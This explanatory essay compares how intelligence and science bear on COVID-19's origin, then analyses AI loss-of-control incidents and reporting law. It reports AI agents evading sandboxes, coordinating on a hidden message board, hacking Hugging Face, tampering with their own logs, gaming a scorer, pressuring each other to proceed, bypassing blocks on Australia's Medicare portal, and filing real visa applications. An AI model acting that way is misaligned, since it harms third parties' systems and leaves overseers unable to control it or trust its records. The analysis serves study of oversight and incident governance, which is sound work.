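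The official's concern was reasonable because Fauci's institute had funded research in Wuhan through an American non-profit, which gave him an interest in the answer. (The sum was almost $600,000 according to a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* editorial among the released emails, while Gabbard's office says "millions".) The agencies could reasonably ask for his help, but they also needed to consult scientists he had not chosen. WTOP News found that the documents do not show him manipulating intelligence or prove that research he funded caused the pandemic. It accepts that people could reasonably debate whether a six-word answer he gave Congress in 2024, at the end of a confusing exchange, was accurate.

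*US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026) notes that nobody had independently verified the documents and that Fauci has repeatedly denied misleading lawmakers or covering up the virus's origin. *Tulsi Gabbard Spends Her Final Hours as Spy Chief Accusing Fauci* (IBTimes UK, 2026) calls the documents real but the science much less settled than the headline suggests. In the release, whistleblowers also claim that agencies punished or pressured analysts who favoured a laboratory origin. *Gabbard Drops Bombshell, Claims Fauci Funded Wuhan Research Where COVID Originated* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that several of these claims went to the agencies' inspector general. If true, the claims would be a reason to distrust the earlier assessments, but they would not show where the virus came from.

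### The scientific evidence

The case for a natural origin centres on the Huanan market, which sold live wild mammals. In 2022 a team led by the biologist Michael Worobey mapped the homes of 155 people who fell ill in December 2019 and found that they clustered around the market. People with no known link to the market lived closer to it, on average, than those who had worked or shopped there, as one would expect if the virus was spreading from the market into the neighbourhood.

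Critics answer that doctors were looking for patients near the market. The American agencies note that the early case definition included a connection to the market. Worobey's team replies that this definition should have produced too many patients with a market link, and could not explain why those without one lived so near the market. This answers the objection about the definition well, but it is a weaker answer if hospitals near the market were more alert than others.

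Chinese scientists began taking swabs at the market on 1 January 2020, after the authorities had closed it. A later analysis found genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, at a stall where swabs were also positive for SARS-CoV-2. The biologist Jesse Bloom found that the swabs with the most viral material did not tend to have the most raccoon dog material. Infected people had been in the market for weeks before the swabbing began, so the swabs can show which animals had been there but not whether those animals were infected.

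A second paper from 2022 argued that the virus had passed from animals to people at least twice, because two early lineages seemed to have begun separately. Two infections would be easier to explain with a market full of infected animals than with a single laboratory accident. A later correction of errors in the paper's calculations considerably weakened the statistical support for its argument.

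The biggest gap in the natural explanation is that nobody has found an infected animal from before the outbreak. After the SARS outbreak of 2002, scientists found infected civets within months, though they took over a decade to trace the virus to a particular population of bats. The American agencies point out that traders may slaughter farmed animals before anyone tests them, and that investigators never find the source of some outbreaks.

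The case for a laboratory accident starts with where the outbreak began. The closest known relatives of the virus live in bats in southern China and Laos, more than 1,000 kilometres from Wuhan, and researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology collected samples from such bats and brought them to the city. But animal traders also move live mammals long distances, and the first SARS outbreak began hundreds of kilometres from the bats that carried its closest relative.

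Much of the argument about whether the virus was engineered concerns the furin cleavage site, a short section of the spike protein that helps the virus enter human cells. No other known virus in its immediate group has one in that position. In 2018 an American organisation and partners including the Wuhan institute asked a US military research agency to fund a project to add such sites to bat coronaviruses. The agency refused, and nobody has shown that the work went ahead. Similar sites occur naturally in more distantly related coronaviruses, and coronaviruses can exchange genetic material. The proposal makes engineering more plausible, but an engineer would have needed a suitable starting virus, and no known virus is close enough.

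The published evidence favours a market origin, because it includes physical traces and patient locations, while the case for a laboratory origin still lacks a virus, an infected worker or a recorded accident. This advantage is limited, since China controls most of the records that could have revealed any of these.

### What intelligence can show about an accident

During the 2021 review, analysts spent two days comparing each intelligence report with both explanations, a laboratory accident and a natural origin. Most of the reporting was consistent with both, so even when it was accurate it didn't help them decide between the two. They judged the rest not credible.

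The strength of evidence depends on how much more likely it would be under one explanation than under the other. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds of a leak. Illness among the institute's staff in autumn might be 95% likely if there had been a leak, and 90% likely even without one because people catch colds. Learning of the illnesses would raise the probability of a leak from 50% to only about 51%.

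A sample of SARS-CoV-2 dated October 2019 in the institute's freezer would be far more informative. If there were a 30% chance of finding one after a leak and 0.1% otherwise, finding one would raise the probability of a leak from 50% to 99.7%. Finding none after a full search would lower it only to about 41%, since a worker might have caught a virus that nobody had stored or identified.

Intelligence agencies are good at finding plans. A weapons programme needs orders, money, production equipment and people who know its purpose, and any of these may expose it through messages or informants. An accidental infection needs no order, and the infected person may not notice it. The agencies' agreement that China did not develop the virus as a weapon therefore deserves more weight than their views on a leak.

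Chinese officials' surprise at the outbreak is weak evidence against a laboratory accident. Analysts who favoured a natural origin gave weight to China's lack of foreknowledge. This counts against the escape of a virus that the institute had already identified, but hardly against an unnoticed infection during sampling. The assessment that reports these analysts' view also accepts that, if there was an accident, Chinese officials were probably unaware of it in the first months.

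Livermore's argument from capabilities has the opposite weakness. Analysts assessing an enemy treat the ability to attack as half of the threat and look for intent to complete the case. An accident involves no intent, so they can't complete the case that way. Work on related viruses with weak precautions shows that an infection could have happened, but many laboratories work under those conditions every year without starting a pandemic.

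Concealment is also hard to interpret. The Soviet Union hid a laboratory accident at Sverdlovsk, but a government may equally hide unsafe markets or a slow response to an outbreak. The American agencies attributed some of China's obstruction to the Chinese government's own uncertainty about what an investigation would find and to its frustration with political pressure.

Secrecy makes the agencies' work difficult to check. In 2021 the official who briefed Congress refused to name the outside experts the agencies had consulted, because policy is to protect them as sources. An accident inquiry would normally publish its experts' names and interests. Scientists cannot repeat the analysis behind a classified judgement, and the public learns only which agency holds which view.

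### The records an accident inquiry would need

Intelligence could still help by finding out which records exist and whether anyone has altered them. ODNI, for example, believes the Wuhan institute keeps blood samples and health records for all its laboratory staff. Institute officials told the 2021 WHO team that staff samples had tested negative for antibodies, but outside investigators have not been able to repeat the tests.

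| Records or samples | What they could show |
|---|---|
| Virus sequences and freezer inventories from all Wuhan laboratories before December 2019 | Whether anyone held SARS-CoV-2 or a direct ancestor |
| Stored staff blood from autumn 2019, with medical records | Whether a worker was infected before the first known patients |
| Laboratory notebooks, incident reports and maintenance logs | Which experiments took place and when someone could have been exposed |
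| Records of sampling trips | Whether a researcher could have caught the virus outside the laboratory |
| Samples and full histories from the earliest patients | Where they might have caught it and how their viruses were related |
| Market supply records and tests of farm animals and traders | Whether the virus was already circulating in animals |

Investigators would need the records on animals and early patients as much as those from the laboratories. If they searched only the institute and found nothing, its critics could say that someone had removed the evidence. An infected farm or an early case in an animal trader could settle the question with positive evidence of a natural origin.

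Some early virus samples may no longer exist. In early 2020 China's National Health Commission told laboratories to destroy their samples of the new virus or transfer them to approved sites, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Report shows U.S. intelligence on the Wuhan Institute of Virology is thin*. Such an order can be a sensible biosafety measure because it leaves fewer laboratories holding a dangerous virus, but it also removes evidence. The authorities could have reduced the risk and preserved the evidence by keeping sealed duplicates at one secure site. New blood tests cannot replace the old samples, since most people have now been infected or vaccinated.

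China would have more reason to share the remaining evidence if the inquiry could not assign blame, as in aviation accident investigations. But it would also have to believe that other governments and courts would not use the findings against it. In March 2025 a federal judge in Missouri ordered China to pay about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment early in the pandemic.

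## Classifying loss of control over an AI system

An AI agent is a model that can run software and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Like a faulty pump, it can cause harm that nobody planned, but it can also look for ways around whatever blocks it.

Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts for governments, uses "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control. A chatbot that flatters people to win high ratings is misaligned, but its developer can retrain it or switch it off.

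### AI safety and AI security

Lin and colleagues define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. These definitions apply the usual test of intent, but they don't cover cases where the AI system is itself the attacker. In their account of security, an adversary exploits a weakness to reach something of value, and the adversaries they list are hackers, criminal groups, states and malicious insiders.

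Other writers distinguish safety from security differently. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report counted criminal misuse of AI as a safety problem, and that some researchers treat resistance to attack as part of safety. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) found that the safety and security research communities had developed somewhat separately and lacked agreed definitions. It called for risk managers to use both traditions and to learn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

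### Accident, insider or both

The accident view goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design of an AI system. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot earns a reward whenever it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera. They called this reward hacking, and the remedy is a better reward. Lin and colleagues also classified misaligned objectives as a safety problem, even if a future system pursued them with superhuman ability.

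On the insider view, an AI agent is like an employee who has passes and passwords and may turn against the company. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) assumed that a model might be deliberately trying to defeat its safeguards and asked whether the safeguards would still work. They had GPT-4 hide flaws in programs it wrote, and tested whether a weaker but trusted model and a few human checks would catch them. A nuclear operator does much the same when it plans for a design basis threat. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explicitly compared AI models to insiders in a 2025 study subtitled "How LLMs could be insider threats".

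On a hybrid view, loss of control starts as a safety problem and becomes a security problem. A fault in training leads to an AI system that defenders may have to handle as they would an intruder. This reverses the case of the saboteur who cuts a reactor's power, where an attack causes an accident.

Five questions help to choose between these views, and a defective pump and a human insider give nearly opposite answers to them.

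| Question | Defective pump | Human insider |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone intend the harm? | No | Yes |
| Does the source respond to countermeasures? | No | Yes |
| Does it conceal what it is doing? | No, though a fault can go unnoticed | Yes |
| Do separate failures stay independent? | Often, unless they share a cause | No, because one person can arrange several |
| Can penalties reach it? | No, only the people responsible for it | Yes |

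If the source of the harm adapts, a safeguard that worked last month may fail this month. If it hides what it does, investigators cannot take its records at face value. Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards gives the chance that they all fail only if the failures are independent. The threat of punishment deters only someone who would mind being punished.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

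In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. It ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and turned off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full ability. To pass a task, an agent had to exploit a specific weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag.

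Many tasks may have been impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

The agents were not supposed to communicate, but by the time of the break-in they had been doing so for two months by leaving messages in an internal service that supplied them with software.

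| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents gain internet access they should not have, and around this time an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on duty advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity brings down the software service, and OpenAI replaces it, which erases the messages |
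| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face therefore noticed the break-in first. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. When they reported the credentials, they learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them because of the attack. The phrase "accidental attack", from Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, would be a contradiction in the nuclear vocabulary,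 but it describes the event well.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which tests AI systems, and one at Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

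OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". The incident does not meet the strict definition of loss of control, because OpenAI began containing the agents on 20 July and had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. But the agents had operated beyond their permitted limits for 11 days before the alert that led to their discovery. Luck may also have helped, since a large share of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July, and the investigators could not find out why.

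### Intent and apparent motive

There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. The company traces it partly to training that had mistakenly rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received the reward. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

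OpenAI also describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is only partly convincing because its own review shows the tendency growing for weeks beforehand. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. A safety investigator would recognise this pattern of small deviations that people notice but do not connect.

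It is harder to say whether the agents intended harm. In the reasoning they write out as they work, many of them said that Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted this and then wrote, "peers doing it. We should continue." The closest human parallel is the technician with the noisy alarm. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

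The two main accounts emphasize different motives. OpenAI's technical report says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They used an AI model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and the solutions for about 30%.

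The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they thought they needed a way to make a false solution look genuine. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents attacked Hugging Face for something that could not have improved their scores.

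These findings about motive are tentative because the model that classified the reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often took the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They used it because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days at OpenAI. The questions they agreed on with OpenAI also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse.

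### Adapting and concealing

OpenAI's repairs in early July closed the routes it knew about, but within about a day of the restart, agents had found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet. A mechanical part such as a pump does not find a way around a repair. But these were new runs and the old messages were gone, so the agents had not carried over a grudge or a plan. OpenAI says the agents had been trained during the period when the first message board existed, which probably made them more likely to build another. In this respect they resemble bacteria that have become resistant to a drug more than a burglar who returns with better tools.

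Once the attack had begun, agents changed their methods when an automatic check stopped them. They adapted less well when Hugging Face locked them out. One agent attributed the loss of access to an overloaded server and decided to wait.

The evidence on concealment is also mixed. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their data expressed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded, in what looked like small tests. The agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer, and the investigators found only a few weak signs that they tried to deceive people. In one of the clearest cases, an agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in harmless-sounding terms. But a search found no agent that reported another to a human, although between three and six considered it.

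OpenAI and the outside investigators seem to disagree about how far the tampering succeeded. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs visible to its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in at least 96 of the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. More skilful tampering might have left no trace in either set of records.

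The agents wrote down their plan where their developer could read it, which a human spy would not do. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but that system was not running on these tests. The estimate benefits from hindsight, but it suggests that defenders had an advantage over these agents that they would not have over a careful insider.

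### Agents that share what they find

Sandboxing relies partly on escapes being independent, so that one agent's escape doesn't help others get out. Suppose a sandbox stops 999 of every 1,000 agents. If 10,000 agents work separately, about ten will escape. But if one of those ten can tell the rest how it escaped, thousands may follow, and the failure rate of one in 1,000 is no longer a good guide to how many will get out.

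OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the message board connected many that were meant to work alone. The agents were copies of the same two models, so they tended to respond alike. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part in the attack. Engineers would call the shared models a common cause of failure, but unlike faulty relays, the agents also divided up the work and persuaded one another. One agent hesitated because it had no authority to attack a real company. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission.

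Agents also sometimes dissuaded one another. When one asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied. A few agents refused to join the attack.

OpenAI concluded that each of its security aims needs several controls that do not depend on one another. Nuclear engineers have the same rule for safety channels. The software service had broken that rule because the system meant to keep agents off the internet also carried their messages.

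### What punishment and instructions can change

Fines and prison can affect OpenAI and its staff, but not an agent. The nearest equivalent is shutting the agent down, yet several dozen agents or more were involved in experiments that risked ending their own runs to get information that would help the others. One reasoned that its chance of success was already close to zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." The threat of punishment, which deters some human insiders, would have had little effect on these agents.

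Instructions seem to have far more effect. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym tasks. In some tests, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers normally get. This is the best evidence for the accident view, because new instructions would not make a disloyal insider loyal. However, the experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI ran them on its own models.

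Together, the answers fit the hybrid view best. The harm began with badly chosen rewards, impossible tasks and warnings that nobody followed up, all of which safety methods can address. By 8 July those methods were no longer enough, because the system could find a second way out after OpenAI had closed the first. The company published its first statement, OpenAI (2026), under the heading "Security" and referred to a "security incident". Its August technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment, the work of making a system pursue what its developers intend. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that both had failed equally.

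### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests, in some cases as early as April. Anadolu Agency, the Turkish news service, reported that the tests had been misconfigured and that the models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious package in a public software library, which ran on 15 systems.

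The accident view fits this case better than it fits OpenAI's. If engineers leave a test connected to real computers, a model can do damage without having to get past any safeguards. The case therefore provides less evidence about how models respond to countermeasures. The first remedy is to check the set-up before each test. The case still created a security problem for those who ran the package, because they had to deal with malicious software whatever the reason for its release.

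The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has described other incidents, in which agents left their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such events and independent researchers to investigate the most serious, asking what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training had produced them. Such an investigation would draw on both the security and safety traditions, because researchers would look for a motive, as a detective would, and then study how training had shaped it, as an engineer would.

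### Whether "adversary" is the right word

Many people object to calling an AI system an adversary or an insider. The words suggest malice and a lasting purpose, and nobody has shown that these models have either. They can also shift attention away from the people who built and tested the system. OpenAI said in the title of its first statement that the two companies "partner to address" the incident, which makes it sound as if an outsider had attacked both.

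The usual reply is that defenders only need to predict what the system will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this argument about chess computers. A player can anticipate the machine's moves far better by assuming it wants to win than by studying its circuits, without having to believe it wants anything.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because the prediction depends on which adversary the defender has in mind. A defender expecting thieves who wanted the answers would have predicted that the agents would stop once they could produce the flags, but they carried on for days. One expecting spies would have looked for attempts to deceive staff and might have dismissed the written reasoning as a probable lie. For a test like ExploitGym, a useful threat description would specify thousands of tireless copies that share discoveries, tamper with automatic records, obey messages from strangers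 and mostly write down what they are about to do. Later models may not write down their plans. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents ignored the risk of anyone reading their reasoning because OpenAI tries not to train models on it, so a developer that did train on reasoning might teach its models to hide their plans.

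## Assigning responsibility for loss of AI control

When an AI agent escapes its developer's control because of faulty training and then breaks into other people's computers, a safety regulator and a security agency both have good reasons to take charge. In most countries neither has clear authority over the developer. Britain and the United States have institutes that study the problem but cannot give developers orders. The European Union and some American states require developers to report serious incidents, but these rules exclude many cases in which nobody gets hurt.

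### The British and American institutes

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks, crime and help with making chemical or biological weapons, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its research on loss of control, although the new name suggests that it gave up work on accidents. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, which tests whether a model can obtain money and computers, copy itself and keep running. That July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

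The institute is part of the government's science and technology department and has no legal powers over developers, who let it test their models by agreement. It can warn ministers about a model, but it cannot demand an incident report or order a company to shut an agent down.

Its American counterpart also began as a safety institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and more recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The center has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report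 informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress the center's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

### Reporting duties in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. These deadlines depend on the harm, so a company does not have to decide whether the event was an accident or an attack before reporting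 it.

The code also requires every company that signs it to assess four risks, including loss of control. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A developer could argue that this exemption covers a model it never planned to release, like the one that powered most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Under the law, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly raises the risk of a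 catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois lawmakers took up a bill on the same subject, SB 315. A developer may therefore have to report one event to several states, each with its own deadline.

### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent's hacking ability. On 1 March the agent leaves its test environment and enters a hospital's network without being told to. It copies the records of 2,000 patients and crashes the appointment system for a few hours. The hospital notices on 2 March but does not know who was responsible. On 10 March the developer finds the agent's activity in its own logs. No patient is harmed.

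| Place | Whom the hospital must tell | Whom the developer must tell | Who could make the developer stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Health authorities and the data protection regulator, by 5 March | Nobody, under any law specific to AI | A court |
| European Union | The national cybersecurity authority, by 3 March, with a fuller report by 5 March; the data protection authority, by 5 March | The AI Office, by 15 March, if the code covers the model | The European Commission, which can demand safeguards or restrict the model's sale |
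| California | The state health department and the patients, within 15 business days | Nobody, because the agent injured no one | A court, if the attorney general asks |
| US federal law | The health department, by 1 May | Nobody by statute, though the White House expects immediate disclosure | A court, if a federal agency asks |

A California hospital would have to meet both the state and federal deadlines. A 2022 federal law also calls for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious intrusions within 72 hours, but it depends on detailed rules that CISA postponed until 2026.

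The hospital reports first without knowing the cause, and the developer that knows it reports later, to a different office, or not at all. In the European Union, the cybersecurity authority might have the hospital's report for more than a week before the AI Office received the developer's, and someone would then have to notice that both concerned the same event. There was a similar problem with the fertilizer plant at West, where nobody compared the reports that different agencies held.

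If the crash had delayed treatment and a patient had died, California's law would probably apply and the developer would have until 25 March to report. In the European Union, the five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach would still expire first. The two-day limit for irreversible disruption would not apply, because staff could restore the system within hours.

The hospital can disconnect its network and the developer can shut down the agent, and either would be faster than waiting for an official order. An order matters more if the developer disputes the evidence or wants to resume testing before it understands what went wrong. The European Commission's power to restrict sales is poorly suited to that situation because a company can keep testing a model it does not sell.

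### The entry into Australia's Medicare portal

A similar incident occurred in Australia in June 2026. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had met blocks and found a way around them, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

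The agent discovered that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct who knew what and when.

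| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the entry |
|---|---|---:|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the entry after reviewing past tests and training | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness, informs the national signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
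| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the entry | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. If OpenAI had followed the European code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, it would have sent its notice by 17 August instead of 10 September. California's law would not have required a report, because nobody was injured. No deadline would have affected the first 54 days, before OpenAI found the entry in its records.

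At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but that he now thought it better to warn people even with partial information. He also agreed that the Australians might never have discovered the entry without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If he is right, requiring developers to monitor their agents and check old records would matter at least as much as setting a deadline. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on such a review and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents.

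The government's handling was slow in a different way. Services Australia treated the entry purely as a cybersecurity incident, rated the impact as low and told its minister that the breach had no regulatory implications. On 19 September one of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had involved the AI Safety Institute. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity said that no one had, because the first task had been to get the matter "nailed down from a cyber incident perspective".

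The low rating was reasonable for security because the portal was an old system that held mostly aggregate statistics. For safety, the entry was a near miss, because the agent might have done the same to a hospital's computers. Albanese later called the direct effects minor but warned that such an incident could be more serious elsewhere.

The extent of the activity also took time to establish. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contacts with three other Australian sites seemed entirely normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government sites.

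### Who took up the Medicare case

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, contacted OpenAI the day after it learned of the entry and later helped with a forensic investigation. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would also examine why government systems failed to detect the agent. The prime minister's department led a separate review of the government's procedures with five other bodies, including the Directorate and the AI Safety Institute. A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI and Anthropic.

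The police did not investigate. They told parliament that nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Prosecution would have been difficult anyway, because hacking laws usually require that a person knew the access was unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have been aware of this entry at the time.

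On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations from the review, though it did not publish the findings behind them. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to consider requiring AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour", to be reported within a set time. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both companies had acknowledged to parliament that developers could, at the time, decide for themselves whether to tell the government. Both said they would welcome a legal duty to report incidents.

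Another recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a model did harm and the company that developed it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that the company or the agent intended anything. In Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, the American security specialist Bruce Schneier makes the same argument about responsibility by analogy with a dog's owner, who has to answer for it if the dog bites someone.

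The review also suggested protecting companies that report incidents and near misses. It cited Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how officials can use what a company tells them about a cyber-attack. This protection could conflict with the proposed offence, just as safety inquiries conflict with prosecutions after air crashes. If the law protected the report itself, companies would report more readily, and prosecutors could still use evidence they found independently.

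The Australian government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 to create an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or do not notify the government quickly. The AI Safety Institute would do the checks. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find enough people with the skills to test models and investigate incidents.

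### American inquiries and the Super Intelligence Force

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is conducting the main American inquiry. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the inquiry on 30 September 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). In October the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

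The FTC's powers are better suited to determining whether a company misled its customers than how training shaped an agent's behaviour. The inquiry also covers METR, two of whose researchers had investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. Outside investigators may be less willing to take on such work if they expect to face an inquiry themselves.

The Senate and several states have begun their own inquiries. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face intrusion. In November, California sued the company for civil penalties, alleging that it knowingly tested powerful hacking models without proper oversight. Thomas reports in *Arizona investigating OpenAI, other firms over possible rogue agents* that Arizona's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into the apparent infiltration of banks.

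In October President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Its charter includes a review of how companies and agencies report breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do.

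The Force soon told developers to disclose incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the case that preceded this demand, which Anthropic reported itself. When a test version of a government form failed to load, an Anthropic model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there.

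The Force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training. The demand for immediate disclosure does not appear to rest on a new law. In a September accord with the White House, the leading companies had also promised to set up internal control teams and hire outside auditors. They were to do this by the end of 2026, and an independent committee was to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

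Andrew Ferguson, one of the Force's leaders, also chairs the FTC, which is investigating the industry. This may encourage developers to report incidents to the Force quickly, since concealment could look worse later, but it also gives their lawyers good reason to keep the reports short.

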